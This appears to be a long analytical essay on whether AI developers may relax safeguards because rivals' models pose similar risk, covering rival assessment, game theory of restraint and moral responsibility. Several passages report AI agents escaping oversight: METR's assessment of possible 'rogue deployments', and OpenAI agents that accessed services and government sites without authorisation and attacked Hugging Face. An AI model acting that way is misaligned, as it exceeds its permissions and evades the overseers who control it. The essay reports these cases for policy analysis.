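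The example also assumes that all three developers are equally careless. If the third instead had a 50% chance of making its system safe, while the other two still had 10%, and every developer that built the system was equally likely to be first, adding the third would reduce the risk from 86.4% to about 76%, because it would sometimes finish ahead of a more careless rival. If the third developer's chance of making its system safe were about 19%, adding it would leave the risk unchanged.

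This is the most favourable case for Anthropic's argument that a careful developer should stay in the race. But it also requires that the developer's system can protect the world from later systems, and that the developer's presence doesn't make the others hurry. With three developers at 50%, the risk would still be 49.6%.

### How far the premise holds

The table shows how much risk a second model of similar ability adds for each kind of harm. The judgements about misuse are based mainly on evidence from hacking and propaganda, and may not apply to biological weapons, where far fewer people are likely to attempt an attack.

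| Harm | What a second similar model adds | How far the premise holds |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for tasks that many available models can do | Little, if attackers know of the alternatives and can switch | Largely |
| Misuse for tasks that only a few leading models can do | Possibly a lot, if the first model is restricted or hard to use | Only if attackers can really get the first model |
| Phishing, fraud and other misuse in bulk | More capacity, if usage limits hold attackers back | Partly |
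| Misuse that combines several models | Different strengths, or a check on the first model's mistakes | Poorly, though nobody has measured the effect |
| Accidents | Harm to people who previously used no model or a safer one | Poorly, unless users come from an equally risky model |
| Structural harm | Possibly more harm with each deployment | Uncertain |
| Loss of control, independent failures | Almost a full extra share when each risk is small | Poorly |
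| Loss of control, shared failures | Nothing, if one failure already causes all the damage | Well, if models do not make each other worse |
| Catastrophe that rivals are already very likely to cause | A few percentage points | Well, but only because the total risk is already extreme |

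## Can a developer judge a rival's model and safeguards?

A second similar model may add little risk for some kinds of misuse, but a developer can rely on this only if it knows that the rival's model is similar and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues break the comparison behind a competitor clause into three judgments: that the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, that its safeguards are weaker, and that matching those weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise total risk. In October 2025 they found that companies' safety frameworks did not explain how to make these judgments.

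OpenAI's clause requires the company to "rigorously confirm" the rival's position first. But in November 2026, when an interviewer asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said he didn't know, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

### Whether the rival has crossed a threshold

A developer can read what a rival publishes about its model, and can usually pay to use the model as a customer. Published scores may come from tests that the developer doesn't use, or may exaggerate the model's abilities, since a company selling a model benefits from making it look capable. When a customer tests the model, the rival's safeguards can hide abilities by causing refusals. Customers also can't test models that the rival has developed but not released, although OpenAI's clause covers them.

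Overestimating the danger of a rival's model favours weaker safeguards, because a company that wrongly believes the model is as dangerous as its own can treat that danger as already present.

Even with full access, a developer may be unable to tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold, and a competitor would have less evidence. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having determined whether the model needed them. According to a copy of the announcement on the Longterm Wiki, the model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had improved so much that Anthropic could not clearly rule out the danger, though it had done so for every earlier model.

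Anthropic's policy required the stricter protections unless the company could show that a model was well below the threshold. To be cautious about a rival's model, a developer that can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold should make the opposite assumption, that it has not, and keep its own safeguards.

### Whether the rival's safeguards are weaker

An outsider can see which requests a model refuses and how easily a tester can trick it, but can't see many other safeguards. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Anthropic also searches for misuse after it has happened, so a tester who obtained a dangerous answer may not know whether the company later detected the conversation.

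OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes further safeguards inside the company, including containing models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research and closely monitoring them when it uses them internally. A rival that pays for access to OpenAI's models does not see either of these safeguards.

The dangerous error here is to underestimate the rival's safeguards. Companies may keep their safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, or they may achieve the same protection by different methods, and a developer may then mistake an unfamiliar design for a gap. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to lack rigorous ways of evaluating even their own safeguards.

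Public rankings don't let a developer reliably judge a rival's safeguards. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies using public evidence and a voluntary survey. Five companies answered the survey, and the four that didn't (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) received the four lowest scores. Their practices may well be the weakest, but missing information may explain part of the result, and answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators.

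A public index can reasonably mark companies down for silence, because this encourages them to disclose more. But if a developer applied the same rule under a competitor clause, it could weaken its own safeguards merely because a rival had not disclosed any.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. Each had better access than ordinary customers because the other switched off some of the filters around its models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), covers GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

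Bowman and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests in simulated conversations, including requests for help planning terrorist attacks on sporting events. Claude Opus 4 showed many of the same behaviours but resisted more. The team tested the models without OpenAI's full set of external safeguards, and warned that these might stop much of the misuse in practice. A developer that took the results as evidence of weaker safeguards at OpenAI, and relaxed its own, could have been underestimating its rival.

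OpenAI had a different problem with one of its tests, which replayed to Claude the exact conversations its testers had used to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. The Claude models did well, as OpenAI expected, because nobody had designed the attacks for them, but they could still have had weaknesses that this test missed. In another test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for its automated grader's mistakes.

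Anthropic's team also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because it didn't work with their testing tools, and they could not run tests that require access to a model's private reasoning. Both companies said they were not aiming for exact comparisons. They mostly studied how the models tend to behave, which doesn't show whether either company's models had crossed a threshold for weapons. By the time they published the results in August, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.

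The exercise helped both companies find flaws in their models, but it was a poor basis for deciding whose safeguards were weaker, even though the companies cooperated. A developer can't expect such cooperation from a careless rival.

### Whether matching the rival would raise total risk

The third judgment is about attackers and users as well as the rival. A developer can watch for misuse of its own service and read other companies' reports, but it can't see what most people do after it blocks them, or how many would come back if it lowered its safeguards. The main concern is that it will underestimate how much harm lowering them would add.

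The developer also has to decide which safeguards it could reduce and by how much, considering that other companies may relax theirs at the same time. Its answer can quickly become outdated. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's, so it would need to repeat the comparison whenever the rival improved.

### How the errors combine

If a developer gets each of the three judgments right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all three right only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512). To get all three right 90% of the time, it would need to get each one right about 97% of the time.

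Some of these errors are harmless, because a developer that wrongly rejects a condition keeps its safeguards. The errors that matter are those that lead it to weaken them when it shouldn't. If all three conditions hold, the developer will use the clause 51.2% of the time. If exactly one fails, it will still use the clause 12.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8). The table applies these rates to 100 cases, assuming that exactly one condition fails whenever they don't all hold.

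| Cases in which all three conditions hold | Correct uses of the clause | Wrong uses | Share of uses that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 25.6 | 6.4 | 20% |
| 10 of 100 | 5.1 | 11.5 | 69% |

If the conditions rarely hold, even an honest developer would use the clause wrongly more often than correctly.

The errors may also be correlated. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors', especially under commercial pressure. Suppose wishful thinking leads a developer to accept all three conditions in 20% of cases, whatever the facts, and it judges correctly in the rest. When a condition fails, it would wrongly use the clause 20% of the time, compared with 12.8% if errors were independent, even though it would be right about all three conditions more often (at least 80% of the time instead of 51%).

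### Models that anyone can test

One reply is that developers can test a rival's open-weight model directly. Anyone with enough computing power can run it without its developer's filters and train it further to see how dangerous it can become. If the testers fail to bring out its full abilities, they will underestimate the risk it already poses and overestimate how much their own release would add, which favours caution.

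Government institutes have tested several such models directly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

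Both figures can be right, because CAISI measured more than cyber skills. Digital Today reports that CAISI used nine benchmarks in five areas and placed the model near OpenAI's GPT-5. A developer considering weaker cyber safeguards would learn more from AISI's result, but would still have to check whether the model had crossed the threshold in the developer's own framework, because a gap in months doesn't show that.

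The safeguards of an open model are also easier to judge. Users can remove them, so a developer can usually assume that a determined attacker faces none. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

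So the reply largely answers the first two judgments for open-weight models, but not the third, because tests can't show which attackers would switch.

It also doesn't cover closed models, which AISI has consistently found to be the most capable. When a closed model is the first to cross a threshold, its rivals may have to wait months for a comparable open model to test, and competitive pressure may be strongest during those months.

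Downloaded weights also don't show how a company supervises its own use of AI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Some of the most severe risks could arise inside the company long before a release. Testing the finished model therefore isn't enough to assess the risk of loss of control, even if the model is open.

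### METR's look inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what an outside organisation can learn with better access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also gave METR non-public information about how they used and monitored AI.

METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

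The companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements, in which it had to submit certain reports for approval. But each company could redact or anonymise its non-public information, and could leave the project without public notice until it approved the use of that information.

METR also tried not to invite noticeable comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. It says its work depends on good relationships with the companies. METR also says it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access to their models and free use of them.

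These concessions probably made it easier to get four competitors to take part. They also mean the report can't support a competitor clause, which requires the comparison that METR avoided. The subject was different too, since METR studied agents acting against their developers, while most competitor clauses also cover safeguards against misuse.

### What a credible comparison would need

A developer that wanted to use a competitor clause responsibly would need:

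- results for both companies' models on the same dangerous-capability tests, with safeguards switched off
- results of attempts to break each company's full set of safeguards, including monitoring and protection against theft
- evidence of how attackers and ordinary users would respond if it lowered its own safeguards
- a date after which the comparison expires, or a duty to repeat it when either company makes a major change.

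Competitors shouldn't directly give each other all the information needed to judge their models and safeguards, because a detailed description of a company's defences would help anyone trying to steal its model. An independent checker could examine both companies in confidence and publish only the conclusion and the reasons that are safe to disclose.

In November 2026 OpenAI began a limited version of such access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Depending on the assessment, they can see internal versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to staff, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly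 explain the limits on its work.

Those limits are considerable. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo Research for security or intellectual-property reasons, and can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. According to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded to such criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations currently exist.

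A more basic problem for a competitor clause is that the assessors will examine only OpenAI, each under different terms. A comparison requires the same assessor to run the same tests with similar access at both companies, which takes time. Mother Jones reports that METR staff and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than people.

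Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and publish the results. This would suit OpenAI's clause, because someone with access to both companies could check whether OpenAI had kept its promise to remain more protective than a rival.

A common measure of capability would also help. According to РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026), OpenAI suggested in late November using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Such a measure could show which models are roughly equal overall, but not whether they could help someone build a weapon.

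A careless rival has little reason to let outsiders inspect its model and safeguards, so a competitor clause also needs a rule for cases where nobody can make the comparison. If OpenAI takes "rigorously confirm" literally, it has to keep its own safeguards in those cases.

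## Does one developer's restraint change what others do?

A marginal comparison usually takes rivals' behaviour as fixed, so it can leave out part of the effect of a developer's decision. If the developer holds back, its rivals may do the same, or they may use the time to overtake it.

### Two stable outcomes

In the earlier example, five developers each gain 10 by releasing a model, and the first release causes harm of 100 that later ones don't increase. Suppose all five want to maximize total gains minus total harm. If the other four hold back, a developer would lower the total by 90 by releasing, so it holds back too. If at least one other releases, it would add 10 and no further harm, so it releases. There are therefore two stable outcomes. Either nobody releases and the total is 0, or everybody does and the total is −50. In both cases, no developer can improve the total by changing its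 decision alone.

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Once all five developers hold back, none has a reason to release, but each will hold back only if it is confident enough that the others will too. Releasing brings a certain benefit of 10 and adds harm of 100 only if the other four all hold back. A developer should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that all four will.

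If the other four decide independently, this requires about 56% confidence in each of them (0.56⁴ ≈ 0.1). With twenty developers instead of five, it would require about 89% confidence in each of the other nineteen, even if all were just as well-meaning.

### When each developer bears part of the harm

Now suppose that each release adds harm of 20, which the five developers share equally. A developer that releases gains 10 and bears 4 of the harm from its own release. It also bears 4 for each release by another developer.

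| Other developers that release | Result for a developer that holds back | Result for a developer that releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +6 |
| 1 | −4 | +2 |
| 2 | −8 | −2 |
| 3 | −12 | −6 |
| 4 | −16 | −10 |

A developer is better off by 6 if it releases, whatever the others do. But if all five release, each ends at −10, whereas each would have had 0 if none had released. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Assuring a developer that the other four will hold back doesn't solve it, because that developer still gains by releasing.

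A developer that counted the full harm of 20 would find that its release changes the total by −10, and would hold back whatever its rivals did. Marginal reasoning gives the right answer here, and the developers go wrong only because they count just their own share of the harm. In the assurance game, by contrast, developers can count all the harm, reason correctly and still end up at −50.

The remedies differ too. A fine of more than 6 per release would end the prisoner's dilemma. Repetition might also end it, if the five developers face the same choice with each generation of models and agree that all will release from then on if anyone cheats. A developer that cheats then gains 6 once and loses 10 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if the chance of another round is always at least 37.5%. But the others have to notice the cheating, and a developer that expects a decisive lead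 from a single generation may not care about later rounds.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe a similar problem with safety spending in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). If one company cuts its spending to move faster, its rivals become less likely to finish first, which gives them a reason to cut theirs. If they all do so, they end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems.

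This race to the bottom depends on an advantage in being first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage may be weak or absent, since a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. They also ask why drug companies, which benefit from speed too, don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for more of the harm their products cause.

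Much of the harm from AI may fall on people outside the industry. If all of it did, the five developers in the example would together gain 50 by releasing, and would have no selfish reason to cooperate unless outsiders gave them one. Askell and colleagues call the race a collective-action problem for companies because they believe many companies would themselves prefer safer systems.

### Mistakes by well-meaning developers

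Developers can also release too much even when none of them is selfish or distrustful, because some misjudge the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take a step that affects everyone. Even if all members care only about the common good, the group will take the step too often if each member relies on its own judgment.

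Suppose a model is too dangerous to release, and each of five developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that none makes this mistake is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases the model is 41%. With ten developers, it is 65%. To bring the chance of release down to 10% with five developers, each would have to reduce its error rate to about 2%.

Developers that rely on the same tests will often make the same mistakes, which brings the risk closer to 10%. But if developers use a post-AI baseline, one mistaken release can also lead to others, because the remaining four can then correctly say that their own models add little risk.

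*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar problem in auctions. The winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. A developer that finds it is the only one wanting to release a model should likewise ask why the others don't.

Other developers' reluctance to release a model can be strong evidence that it is dangerous. Suppose a model is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and every developer's judgment is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. If one developer judges the model safe and another judges it dangerous, the odds remain even. If one judges it safe and four judge it dangerous, the odds are 729 to 1 that it is dangerous. This calculation works only if the four studied a comparable model and held back because of what they found. They may instead have held back because they lacked computing power or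 were waiting for a better time to sell.

The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility can avoid much of the unilateralist's curse, which people often mistake for a flaw that affects all agents. But a company under commercial pressure may not allow for its own fallibility.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which would discourage members of such a group from acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that, as Bostrom and colleagues concede, the historical record doesn't support the principle. Many useful inventions would have come later if their inventors had waited for general agreement. The objection is weaker for a dangerous open-weight model, because its developer can't undo a mistaken release.

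### What makes cooperation more likely

Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma above gives numbers for four of them:

- High trust. Developers expect one another to cooperate.
- Shared upside. All of them gain a lot if all cooperate. In the example each ends at 0, so the only gain is the loss they avoid.
- Low exposure. A developer that cooperates while the others don't loses little. In the example it ends at −16.
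- Low advantage. A developer that cheats while the others cooperate gains little. In the example it gains 6.
- Shared downside. All of them lose a lot if none cooperates. In the example each ends at −10.

Trust can be enough to sustain cooperation in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma someone also has to remove the advantage of cheating or make sure that cheaters face consequences later.

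By late 2026, trust between the leading companies was low in at least one respect. In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI said it increasingly had to make important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards, and called for shared ones. A company that paused for a few months could also lose its lead. Amodei says US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

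The loss may not be immediate. Anthropic's shares rose on the day Amodei announced its delay. But *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical TechTrenches blog post, notes that MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares. The rise therefore doesn't show how much investors valued the delay.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways in which developers could pause together when tests reveal dangerous abilities:

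1. Each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure.
2. Developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions.
3. One auditor tests several developers' models, and all of them pause if any model fails.
4. The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous abilities.

An agreement could be enough if developers only need assurance that others will hold back too. The shared auditor would also help with the unilateralist's curse, because no developer could rely on its own optimistic reading of the tests. If some developers gain by cheating, the agreement would need to be backed by law or some other penalty.

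### How much influence would be enough

Suppose all five developers in the assurance game expect the others to release. A developer that holds back gives up its gain of 10, and the total falls from −50 to −60. If its example persuaded the other four to hold back too, the total would rise to 0. Holding back therefore improves the expected total if the chance of persuading all four is more than one in six.

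If one developer holds back and only three of the other four follow, the remaining release still causes the full harm, and the total is −90. In the second example, where the harms add up, each developer that holds back improves the total by 10, whatever the others do. Influencing only some developers is therefore much more useful against accidents than against misuse that needs only one suitable model.

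Restraint could also make rivals less careful. Askell and colleagues note that the further ahead the leading developer is, the less reason it has to give up safety for speed. If the leader pauses and the gap closes, it and its nearest rival may both feel more pressure afterwards. A pause by a company in third place might not have this effect.

### GPT-2 and its copies

One of the first tests came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for disinformation and spam. So it published only a small version at first, then larger versions in stages, and the full model in November. It presented this as an experiment and hoped to start a discussion about how other developers should publish such models.

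Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had copied the full model and planned to publish his copy, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy, which they said had cost about $50,000 in computing to train. They reasoned that others could easily do the same, which is an argument from marginal risk.

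Leahy's decision is good evidence that OpenAI influenced him, because he had already announced that he would release his copy and he explained why he changed his mind. But his restraint delayed public access to a full-sized copy by at most about two months, because another replicator released one. GPT-2 was also cheap to copy and turned out not to be very dangerous. Far fewer groups can afford to train a leading model in 2026, so a developer has fewer rivals to persuade, though each has more money at stake.

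### Restricted access to cyber models

Four months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, Z.ai also limited GLM-5.3 to selected partners at first. Z.ai may have followed Anthropic's example, or it may have acted for its own reasons, since any company whose model can write working exploits has to worry about how its first users will behave.

The two decisions also had different results. Z.ai later published GLM-5.3's weights, so even if it copied the first stage of Anthropic's approach, it did not keep the model restricted. TechTrenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and, by doing so, probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

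### OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's delay

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. OpenAI says this came at a "real competitive cost". The Greek outlet Infocom, drawing on TechCrunch, links the pause to several incidents at OpenAI. In one, an AI agent got access to a public chatbot service during a training task, and users' images leaked. In another, agents accessed government websites without authorisation. TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether the pause was still in effect, but the answer isn't clear from OpenAI's November statement.

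Anthropic's six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training. Amodei announced it on 30 November, but TechTrenches found an earlier mention in the prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October, before its stock market listing. In it, the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Anthropic must therefore have decided on the delay no more than about two months after OpenAI's pause began.

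The order of these events is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced Anthropic. Anthropic says it made the decision independently of any safety incidents, and the two companies also had reasons in common. In September, Amodei (2026) had already called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He urged every leading developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. Anthropic may have reacted to that incident, or to the general acceleration, regardless of whether OpenAI had paused.

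Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. The blog TechTrenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, though it accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival that can't confirm a pause gets little assurance from it.

Anthropic's promises have also become less dependent on its rivals. According to TechTrenches, the company's first pledge to slow down, in June, applied only if every rival did the same. The blog argued that Anthropic would never have to keep this pledge, because at least one rival would never slow down. That is the bad outcome of the assurance game, in which each developer waits for the others. The November delay had no such condition, even though Anthropic had by then dropped its general promise to stop alone. It is still unknown whether rivals will respond to the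 delay.

### The promise to admit outside evaluators

The clearest case of matching in 2026 concerns outside evaluators. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of them ongoing access similar to what its employees have. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic did this without waiting for anyone else, and asked governments to require the same of other leading developers.

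Altman replied that such evaluators were a good idea and that OpenAI would adopt them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. OpenAI promised the same measure soon afterwards, in direct response to Anthropic. Its own incidents had put it under pressure to act, but they don't explain why it chose this measure. Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call but made no comparable promise. He added that research was unlikely to slow down and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public.

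Both companies have since begun to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October Anthropic said that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*). They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may object to these publicly. OpenAI began a more limited programme in November.

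In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz extends his criticism of OpenAI's programme to Anthropic's, and attributes the limits of both programmes partly to the companies' desire to protect their intellectual property. CNA relays a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. This similarity is more likely to be a coincidence than a result of one company matching the other, because each had its own trade secrets to protect.

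OpenAI could match this promise fairly easily. Admitting evaluators takes staff time and risks embarrassment or leaks, but it doesn't require a company to fall behind. The case therefore shows that a developer can influence a rival's safety practices, but it is weaker evidence that a rival would match a long pause. Evaluators could still make pauses easier to match later by confirming to others that a company had stopped.

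Amodei (2026) believes this kind of influence is common. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Restraint could plausibly spread through competition for staff, but Amodei doesn't name the companies or practices in this account, and he has an interest in believing it. Mowshowitz adds that some candidates may praise a practice mainly because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

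Amodei also admits that his strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade-off because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. Judging Anthropic's total influence would require weighing the safety practices that rivals copied against any extra speed they gained by competing with it, but nobody has measured either.

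### What a delay buys

Even if no rival follows its example, a developer that holds back a model can gain some time before others offer the same ability. Open-weight models limit that time. At the lower end of the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, they trail the best closed models in cyber tasks by about four months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and about six months after Anthropic began holding Mythos back in February.

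Suppose a closed developer finishes a dangerous model, and an open-weight model of similar ability would normally appear four months later. The value of delaying release depends on how the open model's developer makes progress. If that developer works independently, its model arrives in month 4 whatever the closed developer does. If it needs to learn from the closed model, for example by training on that model's answers, it can't start until the closed developer offers access.

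| Months the closed developer waits before release | Month of first public access, if the open developer works independently | Month of first public access, if the open developer copies | Month the open model appears, if its developer copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

If the open developer works independently, the closed developer can delay public access by at most four months. If the open developer copies the closed model, each month the closed developer waits delays the open model by a month. Real developers probably do some of both. If Anthropic is right that several Chinese companies train on Claude's answers, limits on access may slow those companies more than their published research suggests.

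A four-month delay can be useful if defenders have the model during that time, as some did with Mythos Preview. A developer that withholds the model from everyone gives defenders no head start. Some of the benefit lasts after the delay ends, because the software flaws they fix stay fixed. The delay is much less useful against biological weapons, because vaccines take longer to develop than software fixes.

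Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the training of a model rather than the release of a finished one. It slows the field by six weeks only if no rival would reach the same ability within that time. If Anthropic's lead were two weeks, the delay would postpone that ability by only two weeks, and Anthropic would lose its lead.

The company can still use all six weeks to improve its own security, which is useful even if every rival carries on. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computers, which makes their weights harder to steal.

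In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for research on keeping AI systems under control. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that current models are excellent for this research. Four months is between a sixth and a third of the time he wants. If open-weight developers keep working independently, closed developers can't gain the remaining time by waiting longer, even if they all wait together.

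## Is a developer responsible for harm that would have happened anyway?

Even if a developer's restraint influences nobody and gains no time, releasing a dangerous model might still be wrong. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether people are responsible for contributing to harm that would have happened without them, and courts face a similar question when they decide who must pay for an injury.

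Glover (1975), in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, points out that "if I don't do it, someone else will" is only one of many arguments for thinking that a single act hardly matters. He expects most people not to take the excuse very seriously, but finds it hard to refute for anyone who judges decisions only by the difference they make. An AI developer could mean any of three things by it:

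- Others have already caused the harm. An open-weight model that enables a certain attack is on thousands of computers, so a second company can't prevent the attack by withholding a similar model.
- Several acts are each enough to cause the harm. Two companies release models at the same time, and either model alone would have enabled the attack. Philosophers call such harm overdetermined.
- Someone else would do it otherwise. No such model is available yet, but the company expects a rival to release one next month.

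A company can check what is already available, but it can only predict what a rival would do next month. Whether its release adds risk also depends on how attackers and users would respond.

### Harms too small to notice

In Glover's example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are about to eat, and each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 baked beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice losing a single bean, but they all go as hungry as they did the first week. By Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the hunger of each of 100 villagers, which adds up to the same harm as taking one villager's whole bowl.

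The principle applies to harm that grows in steps too small to notice. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of teaching notes on Glover, distinguishes such harm from cases with an absolute threshold. In an election, for example, a candidate who falls one vote short gets nothing, so it makes little sense to credit each supporter with a fraction of a victory.

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes 1,000 torturers who each used to turn a switch 1,000 times on one victim's machine. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the 1,000 machines. The victims suffer the same severe pain as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls it absurd to conclude that none of them acts wrongly.

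Both examples are about additive harm, such as accidents. Suppose a new model increases each user's yearly chance of a serious accident by 1 in 5 million. No user could notice such a change, but with 50 million users it would cause about ten more accidents a year. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) points out that it is a mistake to ignore such effects on the grounds that the problem will exist anyway, because the problem can still get worse.

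### Two people shoot the same man

If two or more acts would each have been enough to cause a harm, one of them may not add even a small amount to it. In another of Parfit's examples, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway.

In 1984 Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. On this view, all five developers in the earlier example act wrongly, including the fifth, whose release adds no harm.

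It doesn't follow that each developer causes a fifth of the harm. Parfit rejects equal shares with an example in which four people are enough to save 100 lives. A fifth rescuer could claim an equal share of 20 lives, but would do more good by leaving to save ten other people. In the same way, the fifth developer's equal share would be a fifth of the harm, but withholding its model would prevent none of it.

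Parfit's answer also requires a way to decide who belongs to the group. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why someone whose act made no difference should count as a member of the group that did the harm. She notes that Parfit later admitted his rules for defining the group excluded the acts he wanted to condemn.

She also considers the philosopher Christopher Kutz's proposal that people are accountable for what they intentionally do together. If two friends have a picnic and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed, the other may owe the gardener an apology despite having done nothing wrong. But competing AI companies usually have no such joint project, so the proposal would not cover most releases.

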